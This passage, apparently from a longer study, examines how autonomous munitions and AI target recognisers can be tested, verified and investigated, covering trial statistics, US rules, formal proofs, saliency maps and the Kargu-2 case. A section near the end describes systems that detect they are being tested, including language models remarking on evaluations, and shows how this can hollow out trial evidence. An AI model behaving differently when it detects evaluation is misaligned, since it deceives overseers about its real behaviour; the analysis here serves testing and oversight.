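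*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a munition succeeds in all n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 1/0.05. After 20 successes in a row, the exact bound is 14 per cent. The munition may be much better than that, or even perfect, but 20 trials can't show it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
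| 10% or more | 29 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If each munition cost $200,000, an invented price, 299 would cost about $60 million and 2,995 about $600 million. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

These numbers apply to one kind of failure at a time. Three hundred flights at a lone tank on an empty range would be good evidence of how often a missile misses tanks, but they couldn't show how often it raises false alarms, because the range contains nothing else for it to attack. To show a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, testers have to present 2,995 non-targets without a single false alarm. Captive carry makes this affordable, since one flight over a busy road might pass hundreds of vehicles.

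Those vehicles are not independent trials, though, because they share the same road, light and weather. Suppose testers make 300 clean passes over ten days, 30 a day, and only the weather affects the result, so that all the passes on any one day would succeed or fail together. The testers then have ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26 per cent rather than the 1 per cent the formula gives for *n* = 300.

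*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists independence among eight assumptions behind established test methods. It warns that related errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, even when the estimated rate is usable. Testers of target recognition should therefore count different scenes, because another pass over the same field adds very little evidence.

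### Why war differs from the range

Even 2,995 independent trials support a conclusion only about attacks that resemble them. The calculation assumes that each wartime attack is another draw from the same collection of scenes, and that the software behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The second assumption is safe for a simple seeker but not for every AI system.

Some differences between trials and war are unintended. The munitions tested are new, but one fired in war may have spent ten years in a depot. Smoke, wrecks and half-collapsed buildings are expensive to reproduce on a range. In war, civilians flee along roads where peacetime testers would have met only delivery vans.

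An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose a recogniser fails in only one scene out of a thousand, when a tank has a particular pattern of branches on its turret. Random trials will probably miss this, and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent might be acceptable anyway. But once enemy crews discover the pattern, they will put it on every tank, and the recogniser will fail against all of them. An upper bound on the failure rate from random trials doesn't cover this, because the enemy doesn't choose its camouflage at random. Hall (2017), a retired US Air Force colonel on the Joint Staff, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that it was increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary.

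Testers can partly allow for enemy deception by giving a second team the weapon's design and rewarding them for fooling it. A weapon that is not fooled during a month of these trials has passed a harder test than one that finds a thousand undisguised tanks. The result still depends on how inventive the second team was, and it doesn't yield a failure rate.

### One seeker on three battlefields

Suppose trials have established exactly that a seeker declares 95 per cent of tanks and 2 per cent of other vehicles to be targets. In an area with 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles, it would declare 95 tanks and 198 other vehicles to be targets. Only 95 of those 293 declarations, or about 32 per cent, would be correct.

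If tanks and other vehicles appear in random order, and the munition attacks the first thing it declares to be a target, it has about a two-thirds chance of destroying something other than a tank.

The next table gives results for the same seeker in three places. The last column shows the effect of raising the threshold so that the seeker declares 80 per cent of tanks and 0.1 per cent of other vehicles.

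| Tanks among all vehicles | Vehicles classified correctly | Declarations that are right | Declarations that are right, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (an armoured column) | 97.4% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 (a contested town) | 98.0% | 32% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 (ordinary traffic) | 98.0% | 5% | 44% |

The seeker could truthfully be advertised as about 98 per cent accurate in both the town and ordinary traffic, although it would be quite useful in the town and very poor in traffic. Its accuracy is slightly lower against the armoured column, where it performs best. In the town, a seeker that never declared a target would be 99 per cent accurate, because it would be right about every vehicle that wasn't a tank.

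The stricter threshold helps everywhere, but it makes the seeker miss 20 per cent of the tanks instead of 5 per cent. It also makes the claim about false alarms harder to verify. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent isn't low over a long search. If a loitering munition examines 500 civilian vehicles, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39.

A commander therefore needs to know how many vehicles the munition will pass before applying a figure for a single vehicle to a whole flight.

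All this assumes that the two rates stay the same from place to place, but they change with the background and the weather, as happened when Shaya's networks were moved from open ground to city streets. A figure from one battlefield can mislead on another because the mix of vehicles may differ, and so may the seeker's chance of being right about each one. Planners can correct for a different mix with simple arithmetic if they have a decent count of the traffic, but they need new trials to learn the new rates.

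### What the rules require

The American rules don't state how many trials are enough. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, and also mines, so it would not cover CAPTOR. The directive requires rigorous verification and enough realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon must also keep within the time and area that its commander intended, and either stop or request further instructions if it can't. Testing this requirement calls for trials in which the correct result is no attack.

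The 2012 version said that these measures would "ensure" such performance. Scharre (2023), a researcher at CNAS, called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure such performance. But the clause doesn't specify how many trials are enough, so one official might have sufficient confidence after 20 firings without a failure, while another insists on 3,000. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set.

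Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, again before the armed forces field them, and again if their algorithms, targets, intended surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. Repeating the review makes statistical sense, because a munition tested in the desert is, for statistical purposes, a new weapon in a city. Systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, not at people. They must still be tested.

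It is unclear how often officials have carried out these reviews. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required one. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

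A Department of Defense manual that took effect in December 2024 sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2024). Operational testing means trials under realistic conditions of use. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place earlier, while engineers can still change the design. It acknowledges that opaque software leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios" and that test data often lack realism. To address this, it recommends dividing the mission into parts, testing repeatedly and accumulating evidence as the system develops. That should catch many faults early, but it doesn't reveal how the software will behave in a scenario that nobody tested.

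A new weapon must also undergo a legal review, which under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies from the study and development stage onwards. But the article doesn't prescribe any trials or require the state to publish its findings, so each state in effect judges its own weapons. The United States, which hasn't ratified the Protocol, reviews weapons under its own rules. Hall described a requirement for authorised lawyers to examine every weapon the Pentagon intends to acquire, and a separate safety review for munitions that more than one service might use.

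To decide whether a munition is lawful to use in towns, these lawyers need testers to measure its false alarm rate for buses and ambulances there. If the testers flew it only over a desert, the lawyers can approve it for deserts, forbid it elsewhere or ask for more trials.

### Pressure to test faster

In the 1980s Congress created an office to oversee operational testing in the Pentagon, so that the services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The directive requires this office to decide whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standard for realistic testing. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. A smaller office could still assess a few weapons well, but the Pentagon was planning to buy many more.

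On 30 September 2026 Hegseth began Project Agincourt, which is supposed to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, his memorandum orders a new way of buying such systems that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding". The Army followed a day later with plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests, so the organisation that wants the weapons would also test them. The services already run their own operational tests, but the bill would make the independent office more important.

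Another memorandum, signed two days earlier, applies only to weapons used against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it requires lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and commanders facing the same threat must be able to rely on earlier test results. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

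There is a good case for much of this, because drones kill people while officials wait for signatures, and nobody learns anything from repeating a test of the same battery in the same conditions. The memorandum's instruction that commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon is also reasonable. The danger is that reviewers may misjudge what counts as the same use. An interceptor that worked beside a remote base may have the same software and face the same drones beside an airport, but the airport has many more light aircraft that it could mistake for drones. A reviewer who looked only for changes to the weapon would miss this difference. Ten days is also usually too short to commission missing tests, though it is long enough to read existing results.

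Gallego was right to worry about compressed testing if the Pentagon reduces the variety of trials, because the weapon's behaviour would then be unknown in more situations. The Pentagon could cut waiting time without losing any evidence.

### What the 2026 studies find missing

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked whether a programme office could learn what to do from Pentagon guidance. They followed a hypothetical programme for software that combines data from several sensors and recommends targets through the planning stage of the department's standard route for buying software. Testing had the best guidance of the five areas they examined. They rated it explicit, but only because supplementary documents from the Pentagon's AI office cover what the core rules omit, such as how to set a pass mark for software whose results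 vary.

Lugo and Davis rated the guidance as only partial on the other four matters: data, traceability, maintenance and human oversight. The rules don't clearly require an office to record where training pictures came from or how carefully people labelled them, and they only partly specify how much performance must decline before somebody retrains the software. If nobody knows which pictures trained a recogniser, testers can't be sure that the scenes in their trials are new to it, and good results may only reflect training on pictures of the same range. The ratings are one analyst's judgements about an invented programme, so they identify where real offices might struggle but don't show that any has.

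Richard and colleagues studied agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources of information. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions behind those practices. One assumption is that old test results remain valid until somebody declares a change to the system, but an agent with a memory can start to behave differently without any change to its software.

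Testers also assume they can sort situations into classes and try one example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes to move two army units. One is a maintenance unit, and the other is protecting the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who classes both proposals as "unit reassignments" might examine only the first and never notice that the second would leave the attack exposed. Similarly, a tester of seekers who treats all lorries as one class could overlook an ambulance.

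Lundgren and Wood's study excludes rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning, so it doesn't show that a seeker with fixed software is untestable. Such a seeker satisfies some of the assumptions rather well, because it keeps no memory between flights and runs the same program in war as on the range. A munition that kept learning in use would not satisfy them, and Lundgren and Wood think it almost certainly couldn't undergo the testing needed to make it permissible to field. The study bears more directly on software that recommends where to send munitions, since even a well-tested seeker will do harm if it is sent to a badly chosen area.

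Richard and colleagues suggest limiting claims to a stated role and stated conditions, and giving test evidence an expiry date. They inferred the problems from public documents and a dozen interviews, without doing experiments, and acknowledge that secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. But their advice also suits munitions. Trials could support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 100 false alarms over open desert in dry weather, valid until the enemy changes its camouflage", but not one as broad as "recognises tanks".

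### Whether older munitions had better evidence

Defenders of new weapons can point out that armed forces have never run thousands of live trials before fielding a munition. Lundgren and Wood observe that anti-radar missiles and missile defense systems have been selecting their own targets for decades. It seems unfair to require a new seeker to pass 2,995 trials without a failure when its predecessors entered service after far fewer trials.

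Those who defend using an imperfectly tested munition are right that commanders choose between weapons, and that refusing the new one may mean using artillery that scatters shells across a village. If the old weapon is known to do more harm than the upper bound estimated for the new one, incomplete evidence is a poor reason to keep the old one.

But for many older munitions, engineers had evidence besides field trials. CAPTOR's designers knew its acoustic rule and could predict from the physics of sound which vessels would trigger it. They then checked that prediction with a few trials at sea. Engineers have no such prediction for a trained recogniser, so they have to rely more on trials. Planners also kept CAPTOR where there was almost nothing to hit except its intended targets, so its false alarm rate mattered much less.

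Limited trials didn't always lead to reliable weapons either. The Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep. It also had a magnetic exploder that was meant to go off beneath a ship's keel, but the Navy had tried the exploder on a real hull only twice, in 1926, and it failed once. In the war it often exploded too early or not at all, and the back-up firing pin tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. Building more torpedoes didn't help because they all had the same faults.

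An average failure rate understates the danger of a fault shared by every copy of a weapon's recognition software. If 2 per cent of shells have bad fuzes, an army that fires 1,000 can expect about 20 duds, spread over the campaign. A recogniser that fails only in snow might also fail in 2 per cent of attacks over a year, but all its failures would come in the same few weeks and affect every munition of that type. Some of those failures would be attacks on the wrong vehicles.

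Submarine captains complained about the Mark 14 torpedo from the first weeks of the war because they could see through their periscopes that it was failing to sink ships. The Navy still took until late 1943 to correct the faults. If a loitering munition dives on a bus beyond the horizon, its operators may see only a lost signal and have no reason to report a fault.

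## Evidence from inside the weapon and after a strike

An army that can't afford 2,995 firings, or never sees where its munitions land, can look for other evidence. Engineers can examine the weapon's program before launch, and investigators can examine the wreckage and any surviving records after a strike.

### Proving that a munition never dives outside its area

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely stated requirement. Its most popular form, according to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), is model checking, in which a computer checks that the requirement holds in every situation the program can reach.

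Take a much simplified loitering munition that is always either searching, tracking or diving. At each step it receives three yes-or-no reports: whether a signal matches its library, whether it is inside its assigned area, and whether the operator has called off the attack. Its program has two rules:

- When searching, start tracking if there is a match inside the area.
- When tracking, start diving if the match persists and nobody has called off the attack.

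The munition must never start a dive outside its area. The program's next move depends only on what it is doing now and on the present reports, so a computer can check this requirement by going through all 3 × 8 = 24 combinations of the two. It doesn't have to try every sequence of reports that could arrive in a 100-step flight, of which there are 8^100, or about 10^90. The search finds that if the munition picks up a signal just inside the boundary and the wind then carries it out, it will dive anyway, because the diving rule doesn't check the area. The programmer adds that check and repeats the search, which now finds no case in which the munition starts a dive outside its area.

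No number of successful trials could establish as much as the proof does, because trials always leave some combinations untested. But the proof covers only the stated requirement, so a munition that starts its dive inside the area and drifts out on the way down still meets it.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied model checking to software for search and rescue, satellites and a car's cruise control. They checked only the part that makes decisions, and tried every combination of reports that might reach it. Ideally, an engineer would prove

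□ ¬bad,

where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not", so that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues settled for

□ **B** ¬bad,

where **B** means "the system believes that". A belief here is just an entry in the program's store of information, and it may be false.

Suppose a proof shows that a munition never dives when its position estimate puts it within 500 metres of a hospital. If that estimate is never more than 50 metres out, the munition will be at least 450 metres from the hospital when it dives. But if an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that shift the estimate by 600 metres, the munition can dive on the hospital, and the proof will still be correct. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are about a system's decisions, "not about its external effects", and they want engineers to state their assumptions openly. "No dive within 450 metres,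 provided that the position error stays below 50" is a more useful claim than "no dive near a hospital", because it identifies the error that testers still have to measure.

Target recognition has the same problem. Even if a munition is proven to dive only when its seeker identifies a tank, it will still dive when the seeker wrongly identifies one.

### Proofs about ethical choices

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave a program an ethical policy and proved that it chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The policy determines what counts as ethical, so a bad policy would produce provably bad choices. The program also chooses only from the plans it is given. If the planning software offers only a dive on a radar beside a school and a dive on a radar beside a hospital, the program will pick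 one of them, so somebody has to make sure that breaking off the attack is always one of the options.

A proof could also cover a device like Arkin's ethical governor. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, extended model checking to verify that a governor makes its ethical decisions correctly. Their governor forecasts the outcome of each action open to a robot and applies safety and ethical rules to the forecasts. Such a governor could apply its rules perfectly and still allow a strike that hits a pedestrian, if it forecasts that she will stand still and she walks into the blast.

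*Formal Raising* (2026) describes several efforts by other researchers to handle requirements about behaviour over time, including one by Ghosh and Smith that uses a drone as its case study. For a munition, such a requirement might be that an attack never resumes once the operator has called it off. The program would need to remember the order, and the computer would have to check what happens at every later step.

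These methods don't reach far into a trained recogniser. To prove that a seeker never mistakes an ambulance for a tank, someone would have to define "ambulance" in terms of pixels, and engineers train recognisers because nobody can do that. They can prove something smaller. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of the pixels,

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ,

so if no pixel changes by more than ε, the score can't change by more than ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. If ε is 0.02 and those sizes add up to 10, the limit is 0.2. An ambulance that scores 0.5 below the threshold will then stay below it, however cleverly an enemy arranges such small changes. Real networks have many layers, which makes a tight limit much harder to calculate. And the proof covers one picture of one ambulance, so it would have to start again for a picture taken from the other side.

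*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes complete formal verification of whole complex systems as unrealistic, partly because of such components, but still treats a partial proof as evidence. This seems right for munitions, because a proof can rule out faults in the decision rules and let testers focus their trials on the seeker.

### Whether a machine could pass a moral Turing test

Some philosophers would rather judge a machine by its choices than by its program. In a moral Turing test, judges compare a machine's moral answers or decisions with a person's. For example, officers might read a hundred decisions to continue or abort an attack and try to identify which ones software made. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a version in which the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to an ethicist's.

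In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz object that such a test relies too heavily on imitation, which can serve bad ends. They prefer verification, in a broader sense than mathematical proof. They say the system should have transparent principles, rules, inferences and plans from which people can predict its behavior.

Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that passing such a test is good enough evidence that a machine acts morally, though a machine that fails might be acting morally too. Even if Bohn is right, an army needs to know what a munition will do in a case that no judge has considered. A hundred good decisions are only a sample, but a lawyer who can read the program's rule can at least tell what it will do with the next set of reports.

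The test also measures the wrong output if it covers only what a machine writes. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether people or GPT-4, a language model, had written them. They rated the model's higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. But a weapon could carry software that writes admirable opinions about sparing patients and still strike the hospital if that software isn't connected to the steering.

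### What a map of influential pixels shows

When engineers can't read a recogniser's rule, they often ask which parts of a picture influenced its answer. They can calculate how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, or cover one patch at a time and see how far the score falls. They then colour the picture according to the results to make a map.

A map of the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision would probably expose one that relied on woodland, because the map would highlight the trees. It might not expose seeker B, which detects vehicles with hot engines. When B reports a tank, the map highlights the tank's engine deck, which will satisfy an engineer who expects a tank recogniser to respond to tanks. The map doesn't show whether the heat or the shape of the engine deck mattered, so testers would still have to try B on a lorry with a hot engine.

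A map can also leave out something important. Suppose a recogniser declares a tank if it finds either tracks or a gun barrel, and gives a score of 1 in both cases. In a picture that shows both, covering the tracks leaves the score at 1, and so does covering the barrel. The map would mark neither, although the score falls to 0 when both are covered. The Shapley calculation that researchers used on radar images avoids this mistake. It gives the tracks

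½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½,

and the barrel the same. But it requires many more combinations of covered parts, and an engineer must first decide how to divide the picture.

These errors can happen without an enemy causing them, unlike the one in the altered truck picture that Amoroso and colleagues described, where the map marked only the sky. A useful check is to scramble the recogniser's weights and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was mostly tracing the outlines in the picture and showed little about what the recogniser had learned.

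Engineers can also record the numbers that pass between the network's layers. If some of these numbers rise whenever there is snow in the picture, the network carries information about snow, but it may not use that information to reach its answer. To find out, engineers can set those numbers to their usual values for dry ground, leave everything else alone, and see whether the answer changes.

Larger systems are even harder to explain. Richard and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that developers of the most advanced AI models can't interpret the models' internal mechanisms and mainly have to watch how the models respond to chosen inputs. They divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and an argument connecting the two. For agentic systems, they think the argument is the weak part, because good test results no longer show how the system will behave in service. Seekers are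 much simpler, but an explanation of how one recognizes targets would also help connect its test results to its behavior in service. If engineers know that a seeker uses outlines, they have some reason to expect its summer results to hold in autumn, and to worry about snow that hides the outline.

Whether the lack of an explanation should disqualify a weapon is also a legal question. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the ICRC's 2021 wording of a proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, which covers any whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Explaining a weapon's effects seems to require more than predicting them, since a recogniser might pass 3,000 varied trials although nobody could say how it works. Aspirin is an imperfect precedent for approving such a recogniser. Doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew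 how it worked, but they see their patients again, while a munition's users may never learn what it struck. Lawyers could reasonably approve the unexplained recogniser for surroundings very like those of the trials, and want an explanation before approving it for anything else.

### A system that recognises a test

Both trials and moral Turing tests assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Arnold and Scheutz recount how Volkswagen's engineers deliberately broke this assumption by finding a way to adjust a car's emissions when it detected a test. On a test stand, a car's wheels turn while nobody touches the steering wheel, and software can use such clues without understanding what a test is. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that the means of examination must be hidden from the system.

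Even imperfect recognition can make trials nearly useless. Suppose a system fails in 5 per cent of real attacks, but recognises 90 per cent of trials and never fails in those. Its failure rate in trials is then

(1 − 0.9) × 0.05 = 0.005.

It has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, the record that was supposed to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more. Without the recognition, that chance would be less than one in four million.

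The concern about systems recognising tests is mainly about language models today. Some have generated text during an exercise saying that it was probably a test, and their training text includes many descriptions of tests to compare it with. A seeker that receives only heat or radio pulses has no such descriptions to draw on, and there is no evidence that any munition's seeker recognises tests.

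A seeker could still behave differently in tests by accident. If its makers trained it on scenes from the same projector that the testers use, it might rely on a faint flicker that no real landscape has. Its software might also receive information that differs between a trial and a war, such as the coordinates of the test range or the weight of a practice warhead. If people can read the program, inspectors can look for any rule that uses this information, and could even try to prove that the decision stays the same when only these inputs change. A trained network has no such rule to find, so testers would have to vary the clues, for instance by moving some trials to an unfamiliar valley.

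### The Kargu-2 drones in Libya

Outsiders rarely see a weapon's program or its trials, so they have to work from what it did. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, in which government forces had driven Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. According to the passage Rešlová reproduces, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small, four-rotor Turkish drone that dives on its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operator.

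The passage is weaker evidence than some publications suggested when they reported that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one, and the "or" makes it unclear which weapon struck which convoy. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel didn't say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

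Experts read the passage differently. In a news article that Rešlová also reproduces, Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning was involved in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that people did not necessarily know whether it had been. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the battle, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

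STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. EurAsian Times quotes STM's chief executive insisting on "a manual operator pressing a button". That rules out an autonomous attack only if the operator presses the button after seeing the target. Someone who presses it to launch the drone and leaves it to find a target has launched an autonomous weapon by the American definition. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, a Turkish official named Demir says that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. This describes how soldiers are supposed to use the drone, but an outsider can't infer from it what the software can do or what a particular crew did. TurDef also reports that the panel kept its sources' names confidential, so an outsider can't easily check the panel's account either.

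Kallenborn says in the same article that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A strike is evidence about who chose the target only if one explanation makes it more likely than the other:

odds after the strike = odds before × *P*(strike | software chose) / *P*(strike | person chose).

If software and operators are equally likely to hit a tank, a burnt-out tank does not help investigators tell which of them chose the target. Mistakes are more informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software dives on a crude inflatable tank in 60 per cent of encounters and an operator does so in 10 per cent. A dive on one then multiplies the odds that software chose the target by six, which raises an even chance to about 86 per cent. But an operator with blurred video might be fooled as often as the software, so investigators would also need to know the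 quality of the video link.

A recording of radio traffic would also help. If the drone exchanged no signals during its last ten minutes, nobody was steering it by radio in that time, but the operator might still have chosen a particular lorry before the radio link ended.

### What another state could check

A state testing its own munition has the program, the training pictures and spare copies to fire, and it wants to find the faults. A state checking whether a rival is obeying a treaty may have none of these, and the rival may want to mislead it. The owner needs to know how often the munition is wrong, but the inspecting state may only need to know whether the munition can attack without a person's approval.

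*AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses on whether a system contains an AI and which functions that AI could command. It found that few people had proposed practical ways to check. An inspector with access to a munition could trace its wiring. If the processor that recognises targets has no connection to the steering or the fuze, directly or through another computer, it can't carry out an attack. A Kargu-2 must have such a connection, because machine vision can steer the drone, so the inspector would learn only that autonomous use was possible. The owner could also load different software soon after the inspection.

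Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, calls for using drone forensics to check weapons after a strike. The most useful evidence would be a readable memory chip. Most munitions that work destroy their memory, so investigators will mostly recover chips from duds and shot-down drones. These weapons may not be typical, especially if the fault that caused a dud also affected its target recognition.

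A stored log could contain the software version, the settings, the times when the data link was working and the picture that triggered the dive. If the log shows that the munition switched to a new target while the link was down, no operator chose that target by radio. With the picture and a copy of the recogniser, investigators could replay the decision. They could edit the picture to make the engine look cooler or to replace the woodland with road, and see whether the munition would still have dived. For a munition that kept learning in use, they would need the exact version used in the strike. But owners will seldom hand over a recogniser, because an enemy could use it to design decoys.

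The owner may also keep a log on the ground and be tempted to edit it. One protection is to give each entry *r* a short code that also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

Here *H* is a public calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. If the owner deposits the final code with a neutral body straight after the flight, anyone can later recalculate the chain and check that it ends in the same code. Changing even one entry would produce a different code, so a match proves that nobody altered the log after the deposit. The entries may still be false, because software can write "operator approved" when no operator was there.

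A genuine approval also does not prove that the operator made a judgement. The times in the log can help show whether they did. If the picture reached the operator's screen four tenths of a second before the approval came back, the operator can hardly have had time to check it for a hospital.

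## Self-destruction, self-preservation and self-sacrifice

Some people call loitering munitions "suicide drones" because the attack dive destroys the whole munition, including its memory chip. The nickname, which appears in *Loitering Munitions* (2017), a survey by Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, implies that the munition gives up something of its own. Whether a smarter munition might refuse to attack in order to preserve itself depends on whether it has anything of its own to give up.

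A machine destroys itself when its own operation brings about its end. An artillery shell does this, and so does an electrical fuse, which protects the rest of the circuit by melting. Neither needs information about what will happen to it.

Self-preservation is any behaviour that keeps a system in existence or in operation, whatever its cause. A motor that cuts out before it overheats preserves itself. So does a cruise missile that climbs to clear a hill, although it will explode ten minutes later. The climb and the explosion don't conflict, because the missile's designers wanted it to stay intact only until it reached the target.

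Self-sacrifice is knowingly giving up one's own existence or interests for the sake of something else. A fuse is destroyed when it protects a circuit, but it doesn't sacrifice itself, because it knows nothing and has no interests.

### What self-sacrifice requires

*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) summarises the philosopher Mark Overvold's three conditions for self-sacrifice: the agent must expect to end up worse off, she must act voluntarily, and she must have had an alternative that she correctly believed would be better for her. In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) added that people presumably keep the word for very great losses, so giving a stranger the last biscuit wouldn't count.

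Self-sacrifice also requires a net loss. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, considers a man who gives money to charity because keeping it would make him feel so guilty that he would be worse off. Heathwood thinks the man deserves praise but hasn't literally sacrificed anything.

Suppose a sailor volunteers to steer a boat full of explosives into a warship that is about to shell her town. She knows she won't survive, and she could stay ashore instead. The table compares her with a homing missile and a loitering munition.

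| Condition | Homing missile | Loitering munition | Sailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has interests of its own | No sign of any | No sign of any | Yes, including the rest of her life |
| Knows that the act will end them | No | No | Yes |
| Has an alternative | Usually not, once launched | Sometimes | Yes |
| Chooses the act for the sake of something else | No | No | Yes, to save the town |

Small changes to the story would alter the sailor's column. If she expected to jump clear in time, she risked her life without sacrificing it. If an officer would have shot her for refusing, she had no option that would have let her live.

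Among smart weapons, the loitering munition comes closest to having an alternative to destroying itself. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reports that one such munition, Harpy, can automatically break off an attack and go back to circling if the radar it is targeting shuts down. But the radar signal determines which branch of Harpy's program runs, and the munition's own destruction has no influence on it.

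Engineers could give a munition something like knowledge without much trouble. They could store the fact that a dive ends the flight, or write software that predicts the munition's position for the next ten minutes and leaves the entries after impact blank. But they don't know how to give a machine interests, or how to check whether it has any.

The Soviet dogs that ran back from the fighting had interests and somewhere else to go. But the dogs didn't know what the lever on the saddle was for, so those that blew up beneath tanks didn't sacrifice themselves but were sacrificed by the army. An army also expends its munitions, and it bears the loss. Bode and Watts put the price of a Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, at about $50,000.

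### Overvold's puzzle

Someone might object that a munition does have an interest, namely in whatever it aims at. Many philosophers have held a similar view about people, that a person's good consists in getting what she wants. Overvold attacked a version which identifies a person's self-interest with what she would most want to do if she knew all the facts. He argued that this makes self-sacrifice impossible:

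1. A person who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do.
2. If she is fully informed, what she most wants to do is best for her.
3. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary and informed, but it isn't best for the person who does it.
4. So nobody can perform an act of self-sacrifice.

In Overvold's example, a father with little money and a large life insurance policy wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons go on to lead happy lives. Almost anyone would say that he sacrificed himself, but the theory implies that he did what was best for himself. Saying that he acted from duty rather than desire doesn't avoid this implication, because Overvold counts any motive as a want.

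Suppose, generously, that a munition has wants, and that it wants only to strike radars. According to the theory, diving on a radar is the best thing it can do for itself, and being destroyed does it no harm, because it never wanted to last. If it broke off the attack to spare the patients in a hospital next door, it would lose the only thing it wants, so turning back might seem to be the act of self-sacrifice.

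But by the first premise, a missile that turned back voluntarily would have wanted above all to spare the patients, so turning back would be best for it too. Since both missiles act in their own interest under the theory, it can't help anyone tell a selfish refusal from an unselfish one.

### Separating self-interest from other aims

Overvold's solution was to count a want towards a person's self-interest only if its outcome couldn't exist at a given time unless the person existed then. The father's wish for his sons' education doesn't count, because they can attend college after his death, but a wish to grow old would. He could therefore give up something in his own interest for something outside it.

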